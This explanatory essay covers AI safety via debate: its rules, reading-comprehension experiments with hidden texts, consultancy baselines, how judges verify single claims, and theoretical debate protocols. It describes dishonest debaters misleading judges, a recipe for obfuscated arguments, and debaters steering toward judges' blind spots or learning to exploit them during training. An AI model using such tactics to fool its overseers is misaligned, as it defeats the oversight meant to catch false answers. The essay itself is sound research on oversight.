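# What Debate Experiments Leave Untested About Whether Judges Can Verify Single Claims

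## How an AI debate is run and judged

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising systems whose work people cannot check unaided.

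Debate is needed because much of AI training relies on human feedback, in which a person compares or scores a model's outputs and the model learns to produce more of what scored well. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. A person who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. But an answer can have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, and then an objection to the objection would help. Debate lets this exchange continue until the person can decide.

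### The rules of the 2018 game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries to win. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could be told that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing".

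The debaters learn by self-play, in which a system argues many times against a copy of itself, much as game-playing programs learn Go. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate being run. The hope is that training has made honest opening answers the ones that win. This depends on the 2018 paper's claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". According to the paper, whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

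The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and a judge who stopped reading here would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

The question at first required comparing Alaska and Bali on every ground that might matter to a traveller. Four statements later, it depends on how long an expedited passport takes, which a judge can settle without knowing anything about either place. A claim like this, where the argument stops breaking down and the judge must decide directly, is a leaf claim. OpenAI's plain-language announcement from 2018, also titled *AI safety via debate*, describes debaters narrowing their dispute until they reach "a claim that is simple enough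 for direct judging".

The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels certain. In the example, the judge might have felt certain after Bob's first statement, having forgotten about passports, and certain of the opposite after Alice's reply, not knowing about the expedited service. Debaters also may not change the subject. If Alice had responded to Bali with "no, Hawaii", she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska and she had nothing to say against it.

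### Why one line of argument can stand for all of them

A complete answer to the holiday question would cover the beaches in Bali, the temperature in Alaska in summer, the current month, the case for Hawaii, and every reply to each of these. These statements and replies form a tree, with the question as the trunk, each possible statement as a branch, and each possible reply as a smaller branch growing from it. With ten statements worth making at each turn, a six-turn debate could go a million ways, which is more than any judge could read.

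A single debate follows one path through the tree, from the trunk to one tip. The path is informative because Bob wants to win, so he steers towards the point in Alice's answer that he thinks is weakest. If his attack there fails, the judge has some evidence that the points he passed over are sound too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on an astronomical number of possible continuations, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and a novice can count the score at the end.

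In their clearest example, Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number and how many are in the lower half of that range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks the one he thinks is false. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and so on. A range of a billion numbers shrinks to a single number after about thirty splits. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then checks the leaf claim, which is Alice's claim about whether that one number is prime. The judge never checks her claims about the other numbers, and doesn't need to, provided Bob would have challenged any error he could find.

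The paper puts the general point in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Write H for the judge, treated as a fast computer program that takes in a question q and some statements and rules for or against Alice. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y that Bob could make, H(q, x, y) comes out in her favour:

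∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". A fast judge who only checks an answer with its supporting evidence can handle problems in the class NP. With enough turns and perfect play, a debate before an equally fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a far larger class. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

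The proof defines H as a program that decides every leaf claim correctly, but a human judge might not. The 2018 paper acknowledges this with the example of a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debate narrows to a single inference full of words the judge does not know. The paper leaves it to experiments to determine whether a person can check that inference, and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

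### The standard experiment

Experimenters need debaters who are more capable than the judge, but they also need to know the right answer themselves (the ground truth) to tell whether the judge got it right. In 2018, moreover, no AI system could hold a serious argument in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that their advantage comes from knowing more instead of thinking better. Researchers call this set-up information asymmetry. In one proposed version, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters may say anything about the picture, true or false, but each may also reveal one pixel, which is always shown accurately.

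Most of the later experiments replace the photograph with a story. The stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of reading-comprehension questions built to test whether language models could understand long texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most are science fiction. People who had read a whole text wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about it. Other people then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and others with 45 seconds per question, enough to skim the text or search it for a keyword. The HARD subset contains the 3,360 of 6,737 questions that the readers with unlimited time got right and most of the hurried readers got wrong.

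The HARD subset is meant to contain questions that a reader cannot answer by looking up a phrase. The unhurried readers judged that about four in five of these questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context. *SCROLLS* (2022), a collection of long-text tests that includes QuALITY, gives an example that requires combining four passages from far apart in the story. This matters for debate because a debater can show the judge only short excerpts.

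*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that later researchers have taken as their model. The judge sees a question from the HARD subset and two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that readers most often chose as the best distractor. The experimenters assign one answer to each debater, and only the debaters can read the story. On each turn a debater writes up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the judge's screen highlights as verbatim text from the story. Like the pixel, a verified quote is something the debater cannot have made up, but the debater may still misrepresent what it means.

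After each round the judge may comment or ask questions, states a probability for each answer, and chooses whether to go on. The judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who sits at 50% scores −1, before any charge for extra rounds. One who puts 99% on the right answer scores almost 0, and one who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6, so it pays to report honest probabilities. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge ends up giving to that debater's answer. All of these scores depend on the final split between two answers. A judge who believed three false claims on the way to the right answer loses nothing by it.

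The debaters in that design were mostly people. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced them with large language models and still hid the story from the judge. A software tool marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotes. Each debate runs for three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater per round.

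Both designs depart from the 2018 game. The experimenters assign the debaters' answers so that exactly one debater is always defending the truth. Under Michael and colleagues' rules, a debater whom the judge catches in a lie does not automatically lose, since an honest debater may have misread the story. The change that matters most for leaf claims is in how a debate ends. Irving and colleagues wanted it to run until a debater had nothing left to say that could sway the judge. In the later experiments, it ends when the judge decides to stop or after the third round, whether or not the argument has reached a claim the judge can check.

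### Why hide the text, and what it leaves out

By hiding the story from the judge, experimenters can create a gap in expertise whenever they want, on questions whose answers they already know. The stories are fictional and mostly obscure, so a human judge can almost never guess the answer from general knowledge. The judge also has to rely on the debaters, whereas Khan and colleagues observe that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and work out the answer alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that withholding information does not weaken the judge's ability to reason.

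That last advantage also draws the main complaint. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the hidden-text judge artificially limited, and argue that the gap between people and a superhuman AI would extend to mathematics, logic and creativity as well as facts. One well-chosen quotation can make up for not having read a story, but it is much less clear what a debater could show a judge who cannot follow a proof. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, raise a related worry that debaters in hidden-text experiments may help by fetching evidence and do little to improve the judge's ability to verify anything. Some recent work therefore relies on a gap in ability instead of hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker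 AI Models Do Not*, had a strong model debate little-known developments in science and technology before lay people and weaker models.

### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

A judge learns about the story by reading quotations from it during a debate, even if the rivalry between the debaters doesn't help. Researchers therefore need a condition without an opponent to find out what the opponent contributes. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single consultant reads the story and argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge knows this, asks questions, and then decides. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so the judge sees as much text per round as in a debate.

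Consultancy also resembles an extreme form of training models on human feedback. If people cannot tell true answers from answers that merely sound true, such training rewards models for sounding true, and a consultant arguing for the wrong answer deliberately tries to make it sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

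Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy, in which the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, is probably a weak baseline because a real assistant is not wrong that often. They also test open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, and two conditions with no adviser, one where the judge answers from the question alone and one where the judge has the full text. The two conditions without an adviser give a rough floor and ceiling for verdict accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge's final choice of answer is correct.

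### What a correct verdict leaves open

Such experiments usually lead with verdict accuracy. One debate from Michael and colleagues' collection shows why a reader might want to know more. The debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. One debater said Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the other said he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Both debaters had verified quotes. In one, Pashkov says that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. In another, he leaves an invoice he had taken from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car.

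The judge put 99% on the scapegoat answer, which was correct. The judge's reasons were that the answer felt like the twist the story would end on, that the first debater's quotes came later in the story than the second debater's, and that the second debater had not contested the first debater's quotes.

The judge could check the order of the quotes on screen. The twist was a hunch about how such stories go, and an opponent's silence may mean only that the opponent ran out of room. The answer depends on a claim about motive, that Pashkov sold the arms to frame the buyers. The judge may have tested that claim against the line about the invoice without writing it down, or may never have tested it. The score is the same either way, so a correct answer from a judge who cannot read the story may not show that the judge verified any claim.

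## What it means for a single claim to be verifiable

Whether the judge in the debate about Pashkov could have verified the claim about Pashkov's motive depends on who the judge was, how much time they had, and what they could see. A careful reader with the whole story and an hour could probably settle it. The same reader with four quotations and five minutes might not, and a careless reader might get it wrong even with the whole story open. A claim is therefore verifiable only relative to a particular judge, a time limit and the evidence the judge may look at. Changing any of these can change whether the claim is verifiable without changing whether it is true.

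Two error rates measure how well a judge can verify a claim. The false-acceptance rate is how often the judge accepts false claims, and the false-rejection rate is how often the judge rejects true ones. A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between them. If four in five claims in a transcript are true, a judge who accepts them all is right 80% of the time but has verified nothing. This failure shows up only in the false-acceptance rate, which is 100%. Because a single claim is either true or false, it can produce only one of the two errors. Measuring both rates therefore requires a group of similar claims, or a claim together with the false versions of it that a debater might have made instead.

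*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* builds a similar pair of errors into a formal model, in which a person puts one AI model's claim through a series of small tests. Let q be the highest chance that a test passes a false claim when the person carries it out perfectly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes the test with probability at most

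1 − c(1 − q)

Repeating a test makes a person less likely to accept a false claim, but can make them more likely to reject a true one. Suppose a test exposes a false claim half the time, and the person carries out tests correctly 90% of the time. A false claim passes one test with probability at most 0.55, and passes six in a row less than 3% of the time. But a true claim must also pass all six, and under the model its chance of doing so is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

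The model assumes that c rises with the effort and expertise a person brings to a test, and falls with the amount of material the person has to keep in mind. The paper's simulations involved no people, but this assumption gives a reason to expect that narrowing an argument helps. In a worked example about multiplying matrices, the bound on the chance of accepting a false result is 6.2% if the person redoes the whole multiplication, and 3.3% if the person spends the same effort on five small randomised checks. If the full multiplication is half as hard as the example assumes, the two methods do about equally well.

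### Four kinds of claim in one story

Suppose Alice and Bob have read a story in which Ines, who keeps the accounts of a harbour ferry, burns the ledger one night. They debate why she did it before a judge who has not read the story. Alice says Ines was protecting her brother, who had been stealing fares. Bob says Ines was hiding a theft of her own. Alice quotes Ines telling the harbourmaster, "I have kept his name out of it so far." For this quote to win Alice the debate, four different claims have to be true.

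One claim, the quotation claim, is that the words occur in the text. A verified quote settles it, so the judge almost never wrongly accepts or rejects it and needs no skill to avoid doing so.

Alice also needs the reading claim, that the words support her reading of them. "His" has to refer to the brother, and Ines has to mean what she says. If the previous paragraph was about the ferry's owner, then Ines has been keeping the owner's name out of it. A judge can partly check the reading claim from the quotation and a few lines around it, but how much depends on which lines the debaters choose to show. Nobody can say in advance what the error rates will be.

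The reading also holds only if nothing elsewhere in the text cancels it. Ten pages later, for example, Ines might admit to a friend that she made up her brother's thefts to have someone to blame. A judge with the whole text could check for such a passage by reading on, but a judge who sees only excerpts can't rule one out, because it could be in the part they haven't seen. If there is such a passage, Bob can show that the claim is false with one quotation, provided he finds the passage and has room to quote it. So when Bob says nothing, the judge has to estimate how likely he was to find such a passage if it existed. The judge's error rate on claims that nothing cancels a reading therefore depends partly on how reliably Bob finds these passages.

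The last claim is the sufficiency claim, that these points together settle the question. Ines might have been both protecting her brother and hiding her own theft. If so, everything Alice said about the line could be right and Bob's answer could still be better. No passage states the sufficiency claim, and the judge has to weigh it against whatever Bob has presented.

More of the story becomes relevant with each claim, from the quotation claim to the sufficiency claim, but the judge still sees only the same few excerpts.

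### Verifiable, true and persuasive

Alice's reading of the line may be true even though no judge who sees only that line could tell. This is the simplest case of a claim that is true but not verifiable. Experimenters who know the ground truth can easily overlook it, because the claim looks obvious to anyone who has read the story.

Persuasiveness is easy to confuse with verifiability because both concern what judges accept. A claim is persuasive if judges tend to accept it, and verifiable if they accept it much more often when it is true than when it is false. Suppose judges accept readings like Alice's 90% of the time when they are true and 85% of the time when they are false. These readings are very persuasive, but a judge's acceptance of one is almost no evidence that it is true. If the rates were 70% and 10%, the readings would be less persuasive but much more verifiable.

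Researchers at OpenAI found in 2019 and 2020 that breaking an argument into small claims, each of which the judge could check, is not enough to make it safe.

### The OpenAI debates and the obfuscated argument

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI staged debates between people to find rules under which an honest expert would reliably beat a dishonest one. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the set-up. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding physics but little calculation. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. It had also tried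 questions about text hidden from the judge, but preferred physics partly because the concepts themselves confuse the judge.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and drew attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore limited each debater to an argument of two to four claims within 250 characters, and let each object to the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate on the final round, which should have concerned something very narrow.

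The structure exposed other problems. It is hard to be precise about an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, so a dishonest debater could wait to see which meaning of a statement became convenient. To prevent this, the team let debaters cross-examine a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate, who did not know how the argument had gone since. The team could only approximate this with human debaters. Dishonest debaters also liked to set a problem up wrongly and then make individually true statements that led to the wrong answer. In the ferry story's terms, every reading claim was true and the sufficiency claim was false. A later version of the rules let debaters argue explicitly about which answer a round's claims favoured.

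The team also found that people cannot always say whether a claim is true. The standard example is "The King of France is bald," because France has no king. Under the later rules, debaters instead argued about which of two answers to a question was better. Claim-level verifiability has the same limit, because the error rates are undefined for a claim with no definite truth value until someone rewrites it as a choice between answers.

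One problem remained after these changes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, but neither knows where it is, and the argument is too long for them to find it by searching.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a published number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it has none, and supports this by claiming that no prime factor is below some number X and that none is above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably identifying a false one at every split would amount to factoring the number. So the honest debater guesses,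 the range splits again, and after many rounds the debate reaches a claim that one particular number does not divide RSA-2048. Anyone with a computer can check that claim instantly, and it will almost certainly be true. The judge could verify any of the final claims this way, but has no way to find the false ones.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to point to one means little. They were more worried about arguments in ordinary language, for which they give a recipe. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about equally likely to be true or false if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest person would say, and it should support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues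 for that subclaim in the same way, and repeats the process for each further subclaim. As far as they could tell, the recipe worked for all the physics questions they were studying.

A judge cannot just distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments as trees, and each tree had around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement at any leaf was over a claim that one rated about 100% likely and the other 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. These small differences matter because they multiply. If an argument has thirty independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument is only 29% likely to be right. The dishonest debater therefore only has to lower the probability of each step by a few points, and a layperson is unlikely to be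 able to tell a 96% physics claim from a certain one. The judge would then have trouble verifying individual claims precisely enough, as well as knowing which one to check.

The evidence comes from a small group that worked on a handful of puzzles and tried hard to break its own rules. It shows that people can build such arguments without much trouble, but not how often trained AI debaters would do so. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

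### What the proofs assume about the judge

Later theoretical work has mostly pursued arguments that fail only if they have many flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden one false subclaim among q and does not know which it is, Bob can give each a 1/q chance of being false, and Alice has no bad estimate to point to. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

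In exchange, honest arguments have to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and the main theorem failed as a result.) For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with n steps that must all be correct, a single error is enough, so ρ is n. An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument will lose under these rules. This makes debate less useful but not less safe, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from instability.

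*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with a simpler game, and its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Bob may object that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise he draws one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities he computes from the structure of the argument. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. After d rounds, a person judges the one remaining leaf. If Alice's original claim was false, each run catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so 191 independent runs are enough to catch her 95% of the time. If each round had 99 subclaims, checking every leaf would take almost a million judgments.

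Like the 2018 proof, both papers assume a judge who makes no mistakes at the leaves. They model the human judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer, and they define the correct answer to a leaf as whatever the oracle returns. The proofs therefore give no evidence about whether any actual judge is accurate.

The assumption matters a good deal. Suppose a real judge rejects 1% of true leaf claims at random. Over 191 runs, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of at least one wrongful rejection. A dishonest Alice might be caught in as few as 1 run in 64, or 1.6%, so the two would be hard to distinguish. To tell them apart without many more runs, either the judge's false-rejection rate has to be well below 1 in 64 or several people have to judge each leaf independently.

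Another recent result makes the judge's decision at each leaf matter even more. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that, for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the debate a judge has to look at grows only with the logarithm of the input size. For an input of a million bits, that number is around 20. The method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means, then looks up Alice's value for that step and the two values it depends on.

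This could reduce spending on human time. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited power and a judge who follows the rules exactly, and the paper leaves open how the number of queries would change if some were about human values. But when the judge rules on a single step, a mistake on that step can make the verdict wrong, because nothing else in the debate can make up for it.

A paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, treats the assumption as something that has to be shown. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human judgments, or an AI model's simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution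 of human-judged queries". Supporting this requires separate evidence that people's systematic error about the world is limited and that the simulation doesn't depart too far from their judgments.

Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to gather evidence about the human judges, in fields like mathematics where their judgments can be compared with known answers. They acknowledge that results in mathematics may not carry over to questions where nobody can look up the answer, that judges may have biases nobody has thought to test for, and that it is unclear how much error would be acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also describe a failure that could occur even if judges evaluated every leaf subclaim perfectly. A debater can use a word in one sense in one subclaim and a different sense elsewhere, and a judge who sees only that subclaim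 will find nothing wrong with it.

### Random and systematic error

Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic errors, because they expect random ones to cancel out during training. A judge that makes more errors overall can therefore be the better judge if fewer of them are systematic.

Take a judge who is right 90% of the time on every claim and whose mistakes are pure noise. Ask three such judges independently and go with the majority. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

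0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A majority vote of five judges would raise accuracy to 99.1% if their mistakes were independent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee for majority voting requires uncorrelated errors, and cites evidence that language models often agree on the same wrong answer. Three copies of one model may therefore be little more accurate than one.

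Suppose a judge is always right on 95% of claims and always wrong on the other 5%. Perhaps, in stories, the judge always believes a character who confesses. Asking this judge again produces the same mistakes, and so does asking three judges who share the fault. On claims drawn at random, this judge still looks better than a single noisy judge. But if an opponent can choose the claims, the noisy judge does better, because the opponent can pick claims that the first judge always gets wrong. AI judges have faults of this sort too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites findings that language models used as judges agree well with people overall, but favour answers because of their position or length, or because the same model wrote them.

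| Share of judgments that are wrong | Random claims, one judge | Random claims, majority of three | Claims that a debater steers into the weak spot, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: each judge errs 10% of the time on any claim | 10% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Blind spot: all judges always err on the same 5% of claims | 5% | 5% | up to 100% |

The noisy judges have no weak spot to exploit, so the choice of claims makes no difference to them. For the others, the "up to" matters because a debater has to find the blind spot, there has to be a route to it from the question under debate, and the opponent may be able to take the argument elsewhere. If a dishonest debater reaches the blind spot in 40% of debates, the judge gets about 40% of them wrong, but would still score 95% on a random sample of claims.

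A debater may not need much skill to exploit a judge's blind spot. If the blind spot covers 5% of claims, a debater who makes twenty unrelated claims without knowing anything about the judge has a 64% chance that at least one falls in it. Training then rewards whatever happened to win. The rules only partly protect against this. In Li and colleagues' game, Bob chooses the subclaim at random, but Alice writes the list he chooses from and can fill it with claims that this judge tends to get wrong.

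Some evidence suggests that training pushes debaters in this direction. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where the training signal comes from an AI model, in this case a weaker model judging a stronger one. Its authors think that with current models and rules, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in their experiments. But such limits can also keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error, which may make true objections harder to verify.

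Buhl and colleagues mention another possible protection, which is to let debaters block types of claim that people tend to get wrong. In one version, Bob may overrule the judge on any questions he chooses, as long as they make up no more than a small share ε of all questions. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive the judge being wrong on any set of questions that small. But "all questions" could mean the questions people ordinarily meet or the questions that trained debaters bring to the leaves. These may differ greatly, and a debater could draw most of its questions from a set that is very rare among ordinary ones. A judge who is wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the questions in that set.

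Debaters choose claims that help them win, so a judge's average accuracy on a sample of claims is a poor guide to how the judge will do in a debate, however large the sample. The relevant measures are how often the judge accepts false claims and how often the judge rejects true ones when debaters choose the claims. These rates will change as debaters get more training and choose different claims, so a judge who did well against last year's debaters may have to be tested again.

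## What the reading-comprehension debates measured and recorded

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups staged debates about QuALITY stories. They measured verdict accuracy to find out whether judges who read a debate pick the right answer more often than judges who get some other kind of help. They also recorded how confident judges were after each round, the reasons judges gave, and what seemed to have caused the wrong verdicts. These records are the closest the early experiments come to evidence about whether judges can verify single claims.

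### Two experiments with no gain

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three extracts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. The writers did not reply to each other. The judges in this first experiment could see the story, and they saw one argument for each of two answers, side by side.

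The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story. They saw the story alone, the story with extracts, or the story with both extracts and arguments. Clicking on an extract took them to its place in the story, so they could read the lines around it. Judges did better with the extracts, but adding the arguments did not help. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had also judged it the best distractor. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with only the story, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments.

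Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if the argument for it was longer, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them after being misled. These 21 judges did no better or worse than the others.

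*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals, which the same group's first experiment had lacked. The 16 judges had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. They moved a slider towards one answer or left it in the middle to abstain, once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. Judges who saw the extracts, the arguments and the rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw only the extracts. Larger rewards for abstaining when unsure made judges more cautious, but the arguments still didn't help. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

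Parrish and colleagues also read all the arguments about four of the stories and scored them from 1 to 10. Arguments for wrong answers averaged 7.2 and arguments for right ones 7.5. A high score meant the rater could not think of a more convincing argument for that answer, so the scores measure how well the writers argued, not how many of their claims were true.

While scoring, the raters noticed two kinds of question. In the first, the wrong answer contradicted the story, and its defender had to lie or take facts out of context. In the second, which included questions about a story's mood, both answers could be correct, but one was better or more complete. Even if every statement on both sides of such a question were true, the judge would still have to decide whether those statements together favour one answer, which is the sufficiency claim.

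### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who could skim the story had paid little attention to the arguments. They hid the story from judges, let them ask questions, and let debates run for as long as the judge wanted. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges reached the right verdict in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to the consultancies' 4.0, and judges in debates saw only 3.5% of the story.

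Debate's advantage over consultancy came from dishonest consultants, who fooled their judges 40% of the time. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

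Even a perfect judge would not have scored 100%, because some official answers are doubtful. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct, and Michael and colleagues used these ratings to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5% on judge accuracy. In one debate about the specialties of two doctors, the choices were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". One debater quoted a line from the story showing that they were medicine and surgery, so neither choice was right. The judge put 60% on "Unknown", and this counted as correct because it was the official answer.

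In the 2022 experiments, judges could check an extract against the lines around it, and arguments did not help them. Judges in the 2023 experiment had no way to make that check, and debate helped them more than consultancy did. These results don't establish that debate helps only judges who have no other way to get at the text, because the later experiment can't isolate the effect of hiding the story. It also had longer debates, practised debaters and judges who could ask questions, and it compared debate with consultancy instead of with reading extracts alone.

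### Model debaters

GPT-4's results did not show whether a better model debater would help. In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan of the AI company Anthropic trained debaters by reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions. According to Khan and colleagues, his debates lasted one turn and had no human judges.

Khan and colleagues mostly improved their debaters without training them. For each turn, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 arguments and used the one that the same model, without seeing the story, rated most persuasive. Twenty-one hired judges gave 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. For human judges, the gap between debate and consultancy was about ten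 points, the same as in the experiment with human debaters.

Their best-known result is about persuasion. They built 20 debaters of varying strength, had them compete in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and rated them with the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and this difference was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

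This is good evidence that winning debates and being right go together on these questions, but weaker evidence about why. The stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotes, and the weaker ones were more likely to make quotes up. The honest side may therefore have gained from finding better passages, making arguments that were easier to check, or both.

The 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes debaters trained against copies of themselves. It also includes a comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads an argument from a consultant for each answer but the consultants do not respond to each other. On questions classed as easy, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two, and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate beat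 a single consultant by nine percentage points on both kinds of question. Almost all of this gain on easy questions, and more than half of it on hard ones, came from reading a case for each side.

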